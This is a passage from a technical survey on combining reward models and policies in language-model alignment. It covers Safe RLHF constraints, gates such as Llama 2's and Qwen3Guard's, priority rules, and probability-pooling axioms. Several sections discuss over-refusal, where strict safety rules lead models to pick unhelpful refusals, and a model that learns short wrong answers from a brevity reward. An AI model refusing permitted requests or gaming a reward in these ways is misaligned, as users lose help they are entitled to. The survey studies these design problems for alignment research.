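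This choice affects the probabilities in the running example. With a uniform reference model, β = 1 and response B as the reference for both properties, the rule gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.12, 0.77 and 0.12, close to the 0.14, 0.72 and 0.14 that come from adding the rewards. If the developers instead set a higher standard for safety by using C, a refusal, as its reference, the probability of the dangerous answer, A, falls to 0.07, B's falls to 0.75 and C's rises to 0.18.

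### When the judgements are dependent

Each reward gives only the probability that a response is good on one property. Wang and colleagues note that these probabilities don't determine the probability that the response is good on every property, which is why they need the independence assumption. The assumption is only that judgements of the different properties are independent for a given response, so helpfulness and harmlessness may well be correlated across responses.

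In the original example, the first response wins however the two properties depend on each other. Its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.9, so the chance that it has both properties lies between 0.8 and 0.9. For the second response, with 0.45 and 0.99, that chance lies between 0.44 and 0.45. Multiplying the probabilities can give the wrong ranking when they are lower. A response with 0.6 and 0.6 has a product of 0.36, but its true chance of having both properties could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. A rival with 0.4 and 0.99 has a product of 0.396 and a true chance between 0.39 and 0.4. The rule prefers the rival, which is a mistake if the people who approve of the first response on one property mostly approve of it on the other.

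Such overlap is likely when the properties share a cause. If one doubtful fact leads the same labellers to mark an answer down for both accuracy and honesty, the product counts the doubt twice. If five critics each give a response 0.8, the product is 0.33, but if they always agree, the right figure is 0.8. Adding scores based on shared evidence causes the same double-counting. Here, it makes the rule stricter on whichever quality the developers measure most often.

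Dependence between the two judgements can also make the rule too lenient. Suppose half the labellers read a vague answer as a set of instructions and call it helpful but dangerous, while the other half read it as a warning and call it safe but useless. The product is 0.25, although no labeller thinks the answer is both helpful and safe. Developers could detect this by asking some labellers for both judgements on the same response and comparing the share who call it both helpful and safe with the product.

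### A safety critic as a term or a constraint

Developers can use a safety critic as a term in a sum, as a constraint, or as a gate. As a term, its score is added to the others, so it influences the total but cannot block an output on its own. The reward in *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, adds separate scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a base safety score, and training became unstable when one of the three weights was four times the others.

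With a constraint, developers set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. The best-known version for language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trains a reward model R on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model C on comparisons of harmfulness. Comparisons show which of two responses is more harmful, but not whether either is harmful, so labellers also mark each response as safe or unsafe. The training treats these marks as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary and has a cost of zero, so a positive cost means harmful and a negative one means safe.

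Dai and colleagues would like every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limit the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. They solve this by maximising E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), where λ is a multiplier that changes during training. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When the policy is comfortably within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness matters more.

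For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum of R and −C. The constraint determines the weight, and Dai and colleagues report that this gave a better balance than any of seven fixed weights. A constraint also replaces one arbitrary choice, the units, with another, the zero point. When d is zero, doubling every cost doesn't change which policies meet the limit, but moving the zero point does.

A limit on average harm still permits a trade-off that many supporters of constraints want to forbid, in which a very safe answer to one user offsets a harmful answer to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model answers two prompts and the answers get harm scores of −10 and 5, where a score above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though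 its second answer is unsafe.

To fix this, Peng and colleagues replace each cost with the larger of that cost and zero. The two costs become 0 and 5, the average becomes 2.5, and the model fails. Safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones, so the average is zero only if every answer is safe. The researchers prove that this version is equivalent to a limit on every response. In training, they update on safe responses for helpfulness alone and apply the cost only to unsafe ones. They concede that it may be impossible to find a model that meets this limit exactly.

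Other researchers worry that the trained model may not obey its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of this, and its own method requires the limit to hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method applies the trade-off between reward and cost while a frozen model generates text.

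### Gates and priority rules

A gate is a rule that selects which score to use as the reward for each response. Meta used one in *Llama 2* (2023). The reward was the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety model scored the response below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. Greater helpfulness therefore could not raise the reward for a response with a safety score below 0.15.

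On untagged prompts, this early rule could score a response that failed the safety test above one that passed. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.14 failed the test and received 0.14, while one that passed but had a helpfulness score of 0.05 received only 0.05. On tagged prompts, helpfulness did not affect the score, so a refusal received the same score as a careful answer that was equally safe.

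The reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) avoids the first problem. A response that the safety classifier labels unsafe gets at most −10, a refusal gets at most −5, and anything else gets its helpfulness score. As long as helpfulness scores stay above −5, unsafe responses always rank below refusals, and refusals always rank below other safe answers.

Gates are useful for correctness as well. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, discuss models that should solve mathematics problems and keep their answers short. Being brief is much easier than being right, and a model often learns to be brief whatever weights the developers choose, unless the weights differ enough to offset the gap in difficulty. The remedy is a conditioned reward, in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold t:

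reward for brevity = 1 if the answer is short and its correctness score is at least t, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a short answer earns another. A short wrong answer and a long correct one then both score 1. If only correct answers can earn the point for brevity, the short wrong answer scores 0, the long correct one 1, and the short correct one 2.

A priority rule puts the objectives in order and considers a lower one only after the higher ones are settled. *SPA* (2025) defines it for language models as maximising harmlessness first, then maximising helpfulness among the models that reach the best, or an acceptable, level of harmlessness. Such an order violates the continuity axiom that Harsanyi's theorem relies on, and a single Markovian reward generally cannot express it.

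Developers cannot fully maximise harmlessness before turning to helpfulness, so they apply the priority order to smaller decisions. *SPA* builds it into the pairs of responses used for training, and *CONCUR* (2026) applies it to every pair within a group of sampled responses. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) uses several specialist models as teachers. For each response, the method finds the highest-priority objective on which the response falls short and trains on the correction from that objective's specialist, after removing any part that would work against a more important specialist.

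### Weak signals, thresholds and refusals

Strict rules can leave a model with little to learn from. GRPO scores each response by how far its reward lies above or below the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and the developers sample 16 answers per group, every answer is wrong in 44% of groups, and the conditioned reward gives every answer in those groups zero. The minimum has a related fault, because it doesn't reward progress on anything except the weakest objective.

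The training signal lost by conditioning a reward is sometimes harmful. When every answer in a group is wrong, an unconditional reward for brevity trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. Where the lost signal would have been useful, developers can soften the rule, as *OneTrans-GSR* does with its floor. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to propose scientific ideas, counts only the five primary criteria once an idea meets at least four of them. Until then, it counts the four secondary criteria as well, to give the model more guidance early in training. However, this formula can favor ideas that meet fewer primary criteria. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria scores 5.

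Wang and colleagues' rule handles weak signals better because its slope is steepest where a response is failing. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is 0.99 when the probability of being good is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. If the reward were the product of the probabilities without the logarithm, a response with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 would have a slope of only 0.009 on the weaker property.

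The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is harder to dismiss. A gate treats safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16 as fundamentally different, though the critic's error may be larger than the gap between them. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below Llama 2's threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. On untagged prompts, the gate would have rewarded the other 45% for being helpful. Raising the threshold catches more unsafe responses but also blocks more harmless ones. A smooth curve avoids the sudden change at the threshold, but its designers still have to choose where to centre it. Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that weights are just as arbitrary, and that "at least as safe as a refusal" is easier to discuss than "four points of helpfulness for one of safety".

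The most common complaint about strict rules is that they produce models that refuse too much. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe however unhelpful it is. If a refusal scores 0.99 for safety and a careful answer scores 0.98, a pure priority rule, which maximises safety first, will choose the refusal. A constraint or a gate is less prone to this because extra safety doesn't affect the choice once a response is safe enough.

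Developers can also treat refusal itself as a failure. Qwen3Guard's cap of −5 applies to refusals even when the request is dangerous. The best-scoring reply to such a request is a safe answer that offers the user something else. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) combines the approaches. It multiplies the whole reward by zero if the model invents a tool call, but treats safety and compliance as terms in a sum. On a sensitive prompt, a safe answer that does what the user asked earns 1.5 before any deductions, and a refusal earns 0.5.

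*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) goes further, replacing the yes-or-no decision to refuse with a reward based on the answer itself. The penalty for unsafe content grows with its severity, and the model is rewarded for helping indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. This suits questions with both harmless and harmful uses, where a partial answer is often best. It also moves back towards adding scores together, because a minor failure brings only a small penalty.

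## Which axioms can hold together, and whether they apply to values

The linear pool satisfies marginalisation, and the geometric pool satisfies external Bayesianity. Genest's 1984 paper *A Conflict between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions* proved that the only rules satisfying both axioms are those that copy a single model.

### Why only a copy survives

The conflict arises when there are at least three outcomes and the rule is a fixed function of the models' current distributions that must handle any distributions and any shared evidence. With only two outcomes there is nothing to merge, so marginalisation imposes no constraint and the geometric pool satisfies both axioms.

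The only pooling rules that satisfy marginalisation are weighted averages of the models' distributions, possibly mixed with a fixed distribution Q. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, by Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, proves this for continuous quantities, where the weights cannot be negative. Adding external Bayesianity rules out Q, because shared evidence changes Q if the group updates after pooling but not if the members update first.

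It also rules out averages over two or more models. By Raiffa's rule, updating an average multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the evidence. In the running example, evidence that is twice as likely under A as under B or C changes equal weights to 0.64 for the helpfulness model and 0.36 for the safety model. Updating each model first and then averaging keeps both weights at 0.5. The two procedures agree for all evidence only when one model has all the weight, because no other model can then gain any.

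A group can avoid the conflict by keeping the linear pool and letting the weights change by Raiffa's rule, or by no longer requiring a single distribution. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana) studies rules that return a set of distributions, such as every weighted average of the members' distributions. Evidence changes the weights, but the set already includes every weighting, so pooling before or after updating gives the same result. A language model, however, has to sample from one distribution, and in the running example the set only limits A's probability to between 0.01 and 0.79.

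Others would drop marginalisation. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a Mr X who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors for their probabilities, including the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, because he won't trust a professor who gives this any chance. If one of them does, Mr X should give that professor weight 0 and the other weight 1. If he had first merged the outcomes, keeping only the probabilities for the two states, he would have had no reason to prefer either professor.

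A more basic objection, which *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes to Lindley and to Genest and Zidek, is that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave like one. But a group that acts on its pooled probabilities can lose money whoever holds them. Dietrich points out that a bookmaker can exploit any group that fails to update by Bayes' rule. Take the two racegoers from earlier, with fixed equal weights. Before the newspaper arrives, the pool gives Sugar a 50% chance of having won yesterday, and a 75% chance of winning today if so. The bookmaker sells the group two tickets at those odds:

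- For 75p, a ticket that pays £1 if Sugar wins today, with a full refund if Sugar lost yesterday.
- For 10p, a ticket that pays 20p if Sugar won yesterday.

If the newspaper reports a loss, the bookmaker refunds the first ticket and keeps the 10p. If it reports a win, the bookmaker pays 20p on the second ticket, but the group's average for today is now only 55%, so the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for 55p. The bookmaker gains 10p either way.

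### Averaging experts who share a prior

Genest's theorem concerns evidence that everyone sees, while a separate result concerns experts who have seen different evidence. A pool is Bayes-compatible if it gives the same answer as a Bayesian who treats the experts' reports as evidence. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, define an expert as someone who started with your prior and knows at least as much as you do, so that you would adopt the expert's probability if you heard nothing else.

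Suppose two experts report p and q for the same event, and you plan to adopt the average ap + (1 − a)q, with a strictly between 0 and 1. Once you have heard p, your probability is p. It must also equal the average you expect to adopt after hearing q, so

p = ap + (1 − a) E[q | p]

This means E[q | p] = p, and by the same argument, E[p | q] = q. The first equation makes the mean of pq equal to the mean of p², and the second makes it equal to the mean of q². The mean of (p − q)² is therefore zero, so the experts always agree. An average with positive weights is right only in that case. An expert can have a weight of zero when their report adds nothing to the other's.

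Linear formulas can still be correct if they include the prior with a negative weight. In the earlier coin example, two people each watch one toss of a coin whose bias could be anything. From Dawid and colleagues' general formula, the right probability of heads tomorrow is

¾p + ¾q − ½ × ½

where the last ½ is the prior. Two people who each saw heads both report 2/3, and the formula gives 3/4, as it should. If one saw heads and the other tails, it gives 1/2. The negative weight corrects for the prior's presence in both reports, much as dividing by the reference model does for a product of policies.

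Bradley (2017), in *Learning from others*, argued that linear averaging fits Bayesian updating only in trivial circumstances. Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates Bradley's main result. The 1995 result about positive weights still holds, and Baccelli and Stewart cite it as established.

The geometric pool has a similar problem when experts report only a probability for one event. In an example from Dawid and colleagues with normally distributed signals, the correct rule adds weighted log-odds, but the weights on the two experts and the prior, which sum to one, cannot all be positive. Baccelli and Stewart's favourable result for the geometric pool depends on experts reporting complete distributions and having evidence that eliminates outcomes.

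### Preserving independence

Another proposed axiom requires two events to be independent in the pool whenever they are independent in every model. Linear pools violate it. Suppose two forecasters agree that the tosses of a bent coin are independent, but one gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss and the other gives it 0.1. Averaging their forecasts equally gives a probability of 0.5 for heads on each toss and 0.41 for two heads in a row, but independence would require 0.25.

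This example is also the best reason to reject the axiom. If one of the forecasters is right and nobody knows which, a first toss of heads is good evidence for the one who said 0.9, so the probability of a second head should rise to 0.82. A pool that preserves independence would leave it at 0.5.

Geometric pools satisfy a weaker version that Koliander and colleagues call factorisation preservation. If every model's distribution is a product of one factor for the first half of an answer and one for the second, the pool's is too. In terms of rewards, if every model's reward is a score for the first half plus a score for the second, the weighted sum also has that form.

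But the geometric pool does not preserve every independence. Suppose two models both treat "polite" and "accurate" as independent and give each a probability of 0.5. Polite, accurate answers come in two wordings. One model gives these wordings probabilities of 0.225 and 0.025, and the other gives them 0.025 and 0.225. Geometric pooling with equal weights lowers the probability of "polite and accurate" from 0.25 to 0.17. The pooled probability of each property is 0.44, so if the two were still independent, the probability of both would be 0.20. This example has five outcomes. With five or more, no rule in a large class of reasonable-looking rules preserves every independence, except those that copy one model.

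### When members differ in both beliefs and values

Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum of utilities when everyone uses the same probabilities. When their probabilities differ, a group might merge its members' probabilities and utilities separately, then maximise expected utility. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that, unless one member dictates, this can lead the group to choose an option that every member considers worse than an available alternative.

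Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a sharp version for two members. Let the group choose an outcome x for each possible state of the world s. Pareto indifference makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, so in each state, leaving out constants,

p₀(s) u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s) u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s) u₂(x)

where p₀ and u₀ are the group's probabilities and utility. If the members' probabilities differ, the balance between u₁ and u₂ on the right changes from state to state. But the group's utility for an outcome is supposed to be the same in every state. If the members' utilities also differ, the equation can hold only when a₁ or a₂ is zero. The group must then adopt one member's probabilities and either that member's utility or its exact opposite. If the group must also prefer whatever one member prefers and the other doesn't oppose, no solution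 exists at all.

The problem disappears if the members agree on either probabilities or utilities. If they share probabilities, the equation gives Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If they share utilities, it makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of the members' probabilities, which is another argument for the linear pool.

Letting the group's utility for an outcome depend on the state also avoids the impossibility. Mongin doubts that this approach is still Bayesian in any useful sense, because the group's choices no longer determine its probabilities. Part of the impossibility returns under a more demanding theory that does determine them.

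Critch's result shows what such a group would do in practice. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers a machine that acts for two players with different beliefs and utilities. Its policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one player without being worse for the other. Critch proves that, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, such a machine must respond to each observation o by maximising

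w₁P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]

The machine evaluates each player's interests using that player's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the player whose beliefs better predicted the machine's observations.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. A robot will see the cake and divide it. With equal starting weights, rescaled after the robot sees the colour, its options score as follows:

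| Colour seen | Weights (Alice, Bob) | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9, 0.1 | **27** | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 0.1, 0.9 | 3 | 20 | **27** |

The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Before they see the cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from a guaranteed half. No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, one person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If Alice and Bob disagreed less, with each only 60% sure, each would expect 18 from the colour-based policy, and splitting would be better for both.

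The robot's weights follow the same formula as Raiffa's, but Raiffa raises a member's weight because that member is more likely to be right, whereas the robot changes its weights to settle what is in effect a bet between Alice and Bob.

A system that settles such bets may not be desirable, because Alice and Bob cannot both be right. Under any single probability for red, the bet gives them a total of 30, while splitting the cake gives them 40. Pitis objects that the arrangement is socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than the people it serves, and suggests trying to unify their beliefs. Critch and Russell assume that the players already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so their result suits a contract between parties who cannot persuade each other, such as two hospitals that share a medical assistant and disagree about a drug's side effects.

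The weights of a helpfulness model and a safety model can't be adjusted using P(o), the probability a model gives to an observation o, because reward models score responses but don't forecast what the system will observe.

### Belief, preference or habit

The right rule depends on what the numbers mean. In Tammet and colleagues' Cambridge example, averaging 0.3 and 0.8 to get 0.55 was correct because the numbers belonged to two readings of one question. If they came from independent evidence with an even prior, the answer would be 0.63. If they were the chances of two independent events, the chance that at least one happens would be 0.86. The last case fits developers who combine a privacy critic and a toxicity critic to check whether a response has either fault. The axioms describe how each formula behaves, but developers can't use them to determine which case applies.

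The probabilities in a policy are harder to interpret. They might represent a belief about which response is best. They might represent strength of preference, since log(π/π₀) equals the reward divided by β, apart from a constant. Or they might only describe how often the model writes each response.

The penalty β is a reason to doubt that a policy's probabilities are beliefs. In the running example, where the reference model is uniform, halving β raises the safety policy's probability for C from 0.79 to 0.94, even though no labeller has changed their mind and there is no new evidence. If the probabilities were beliefs about which response is best, they could be well calibrated for at most one value of β. They are easier to understand as preferences, because β sets the unit in which the policy expresses them.

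External Bayesianity is most compelling for beliefs, because the bookmaker can profit only if the pooling rule violates it. Even for beliefs, it does not favour the geometric pool over a linear pool whose weights change with the evidence. For preferences, the equivalent of shared evidence is a shared reward, such as the earlier bonus for citing sources. A weighted average of rewards satisfies the axiom, but so does the minimum if the developers have fixed each model's zero point, so the axiom does not single out addition. Wang and colleagues' rule violates the axiom, because a bonus added before its transformation counts for less on responses that are already good. Developers might rationally want this effect.

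For habits, a shared filter can serve as the evidence. Suppose 90% of one model's responses pass a filter and 10% of another's do. If the developers filter each model's responses first and then choose between the models with equal probability, each model supplies half the output. If they choose a model first and then discard responses that fail, the first model supplies 90% of the output. The better order depends on whether the developers want equal shares or fewer discarded responses.

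Marginalisation is most defensible as an axiom about habits. If two models each refuse half of all requests, a developer may reasonably expect the combined system to refuse half of them too, however the models word their answers. For beliefs, the examples of the monster under the bed and Mr X's professors show why details outside an event can matter. The axiom has little meaning for preferences, because values don't add the way probabilities do. The probability of "A or C" is the sum of the probabilities of A and C, but someone who likes both tea and coffee does not like "tea or coffee" twice as much.

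Unanimity can mean preserving a distribution that the models share, or it can mean the Pareto condition, which says that if every reward model scores X above Y, the combined reward should too. Preserving a shared distribution is reasonable for habits. If both models refuse 30% of the time, the combination should too. Together with marginalisation, this requirement leads to the linear pool. It can be wrong for beliefs, since two independent reports of 0.8 may justify more than 0.8. For preferences, the Pareto condition is the compelling version, and whether two equal preferences should add up to a stronger one is only a question about β. But the cake example shows that even the Pareto condition is less compelling when people agree on a choice because they disagree about the facts.

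Dietrich's axiom that a group adopts every member's certainties separates beliefs from preferences more clearly. He shows that, when evidence rules outcomes out, a group updates correctly on private information if and only if it satisfies this axiom and updates correctly on public information. A member who is certain of something presumably has proof, so a group that wants true beliefs should also be certain of it. Applied to preferences, the axiom would let any model veto any response. Developers may want to give a safety model that power, but few would give it to a model that scores style.

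The best argument that belief axioms do not apply to preferences is that beliefs concern a truth that is the same for everyone, so two conflicting beliefs cannot both be correct. The axioms about evidence describe how a group should move towards that truth. But a high score for helpfulness and a low one for safety can both be correct, and the conflict remains after all the evidence is in. Baccelli and Stewart quote a similar point from the economist Robert Aumann, who thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an implicit exchange of information, but not when their priors simply differ.

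Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty does not defeat this argument. It shows that training on a reward has the same algebra as updating on evidence, which is a reason to use the same methods of calculation, but not a reason for a reward to obey the norms of evidence. A better reply is that consistency matters for choices as well as beliefs. Pitis's agent, which planned to work tomorrow and then never did, violated dynamic consistency, a norm of preference, without making any factual mistake. But someone can accept that norm without accepting external Bayesianity or marginalisation.

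The argument is also limited because reward models are estimates, and several models of the same quality can be right or wrong about the same fact. If three safety critics disagree about whether a dose is lethal, the axioms for beliefs apply to their estimates. Developers could therefore merge the estimates of each quality by a rule suited to evidence, and only then trade one quality against another. By Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, this separation can override a unanimous preference. In the cake example, merging Alice's and Bob's beliefs into an even chance of red makes the bet worth 15 to each of them and the split worth 20, so the robot would split the cake although both had asked for the bet. This is easier to accept than it sounds, since each wanted the bet only because they believed the other would lose it.

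## What each rule does when the models disagree

If two safety critics score the same harm differently, better training data would bring their scores closer together. The combining rule has to resolve conflicts between a helpfulness model and a safety model that are both accurate, because better data would not remove them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) draws the same distinction for people, separating disagreements about quality from legitimate differences in what helps a particular person in a particular context.

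### As the conflict grows

The rows of the table below differ in how much the two policies in the running example disagree about A and C. The first column lists the helpfulness model's probabilities for A, B and C, and the safety model's are the same numbers in reverse order. The next three columns show how often the combined system produces B. For the minimum, the system trains on the lower of the two rewards, where B's reward is zero under both models, the reference model is uniform and β = 1.

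| Helpfulness model | B, linear pool | B, geometric pool | B, minimum | −log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.799, 0.20, 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.36 |

The linear pool gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 in every row, so a reader can't tell from the pool alone whether both models rate A and C equally or each gives almost no probability to the other's top choice. As the disagreement grows, the geometric pool, and with it the average of the rewards, shifts towards B, and the minimum shifts towards B faster.

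B wins because each model rates it well above the other model's top answer, but both may still give it a low probability. Under the geometric pool with equal weights, B outranks A whenever B's probability exceeds the geometric mean of A's two probabilities, which can be tiny. Suppose each model gives its own top answer 99.9%, B 0.1%, and the other model's top answer one chance in a hundred million. The geometric pool then produces B 83% of the time. If B is a poor answer, a rule with a threshold for each objective would at least show that it falls short on both.

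If one model gives a response zero probability, the geometric pool does too. Lee and colleagues call this the veto effect. If the vetoes together cover every response, as when one filter passes only refusals and another passes only answers that comply, the geometric pool is undefined. The linear pool would still produce half of each. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that geometrically pooling complete certainty in one outcome with complete certainty in the other amounts to adding positive and negative infinity.

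Replacing the zeros with small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on which numbers are chosen. If both zeros become 0.0001, the pool is 50–50. If one becomes 0.0001 and the other 0.00000001, the pool is 99–1. Policies trained from a shared reference model on finite rewards don't have this problem, since they give positive probability to the same responses. Gates do, so their designers need a fallback for prompts where no response passes.

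### The normaliser as a measure of conflict

The constant Z that rescales the geometric pool also measures how far the models disagree. The geometric pool P\* minimises the weighted KL divergence to the models, and the earlier identity puts that minimum at −log Z. The proof starts from the logarithm of the pool's definition. Because the weights sum to one, it rearranges to

w₁ log(P\*(y)/P₁(y)) + … + wₙ log(P\*(y)/Pₙ(y)) = −log Z

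If we average both sides over responses drawn from P\*, each logarithm on the left becomes a KL divergence, so the weighted average divergence from the pool to the models is −log Z. This average is zero when the models are identical and grows without limit as their overlap approaches zero. In the running example, Z is 0.378, so the average divergence is 0.97 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

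The figure depends on the weights and falls to zero as all the weight moves to one model. For two models, its largest value over all weights is called the Chernoff information, which *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a Refined Bound* (2014) connects to the chance of error when guessing which of two distributions produced some data. The running example is symmetrical, so equal weights give the largest value. If someone reads ten responses, all from one of the two models, and has to guess which model produced them, the chance of a wrong guess is at most half of exp(−9.7), or about 3 in 100,000.

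The same quantity is a price in units of reward. Let Vᵢ be the best value of the KL-penalised objective when developers train on reward i alone, and V the best value when they train on the weighted average. Substituting the separately aligned policies into the formula for the optimum, as before, gives

V = w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ + β log Z

The best single policy for all the objectives therefore falls short of the average of the separate optima by exactly −β log Z. In the running example, with a uniform reference model, the optimum is 0.51 for each objective alone and −0.46 for their average, a gap of 0.97.

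This matters for agents that act over many steps. A Q-function estimates the total reward that will follow an action in a given state. Developers who have trained one for each objective may want to average them instead of training again. But each estimate is based on the assumption that only its own objective will guide later choices, so the average is too high for situations in which the objectives will conflict. Suppose one action leads to the running example's prompt and another leads to a prompt whose only response scores zero on both objectives. The average is 0.51 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the agent takes the first, although that action's true value is −0.46.

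*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) corrects the average exactly for two objectives. It subtracts a term that starts from −log Z in each state and is computed backwards from later states. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) leaves the average uncorrected but bounds the overestimate by a sum built from the policies' Rényi divergence of order ½, which is −2 log Z when the weights are equal. The paper therefore predicts that more random policies will combine better, since they overlap more. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the error grows with the number of steps ahead.

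### Whether every model can gain

If conflict always has a price, it may seem that some model must always lose from pooling. Lee and colleagues show that this depends on the rule and on the number of outcomes, given one way of measuring gains. They define a member's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that the member gives it. The member gains if its expected welfare is higher when the pool P chooses the outcome than when its own distribution Pᵢ does. The gain equals

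Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ Pᵢ)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

Under the linear pool, at least one member loses. Averaging different distributions produces one with more entropy than they have on average, so the weighted sum of H(Pᵢ) − H(P) is negative. The KL terms lower it further, so the weighted sum of the gains is also negative.

Unanimous gain is also impossible for two members and two outcomes under the geometric pool. If a member gives "yes" probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gain simplifies to

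Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ))

A member gains only if the pool favors that member's preferred answer more strongly than the member does. The pool lies between the two members, so at most one can gain. If they give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the equally weighted pool gives "yes" 0.79, and the first member gains 0.08 while the second loses 0.25.

With three or more outcomes, every member can gain under the geometric pool. In Lee and colleagues' construction, the members share a favourite and differ over minor alternatives. Suppose two models each give a plain answer probability 0.899. One gives a rhyming version 0.1 and a bulleted version 0.001, and the other reverses these. The geometric pool nearly eliminates both variants and raises the plain answer to 0.978. The table compares this case with the running example.

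| Each member's expected log score | Alone | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favourite | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.56 |
| Running example | −0.55 | −1.99 | −2.26 |

In the running example, both members lose heavily under either rule, though less under the geometric pool. Different weights would not help. Even a system that always produced B would give each member log 0.20, or −1.61, and no distribution gives the two a higher total. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups, no positive weights let every member gain. They also prove that when a member is itself a pool, it can gain from joining a larger pool while one of its own parts loses. For example, a safety policy that is a geometric pool of a privacy policy and a toxicity policy can gain while one of those two loses.

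The possibility theorem applies to models that already agree on what is best, so it provides little reassurance about cases where helpfulness and safety truly conflict.

The welfare measure is also open to doubt. By the formula for Δᵢ, a member can gain only if the pool has less entropy than the member's own distribution. A member scores highest when the pool always produces its favourite response. In the running example, always producing A would raise the helpfulness model's score from −0.55 to −0.24. If a policy's distribution represents its preferences, it is odd that replacing that distribution with a single response would raise the policy's score.

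Lee and colleagues chose log-probability because language models learn to predict text by maximising it. That reason is weaker for a policy that has since been through reward training, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Each aligned policy already maximises its own objective of this kind, and any other policy π lowers member i's objective by exactly β KL(π ‖ πᵢ). No member can therefore gain from pooling, even in the shared-favourite case, where each loses 0.08 with β = 1. The geometric pool is then the rule with the smallest weighted average loss, −β log Z. This is a weaker defence of the pool than unanimous gain would be, but it holds for every group. It also fits Neyman and Roughgarden's description of the pool as a compromise forecast that, if correct, would make the experts least wrong on average.

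### Compromise or fair shares

Someone could still object to compromise. If 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want long ones, a system that always writes medium-length answers gives nobody what they asked for. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make fair shares an axiom. They group people by their favourite response and require each response's probability to be at least a fraction α of its group's share. The random dictatorship meets the axiom with α = 1, so each response gets its group's full share.

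The axiom conflicts with majority rule. Suppose 45% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 45% rank them C, B, A, and 10% put B first. B beats A by 55% to 45% and beats C by the same margin. A response that beats every other head to head is a Condorcet winner, and many voting rules always choose it. Such a rule would produce B every time here, while fair shares would produce it one time in ten. If the Condorcet winner gets all the probability, every group with another favourite gets none, so no rule can both guarantee shares and always choose the Condorcet winner, as Kim and colleagues prove.

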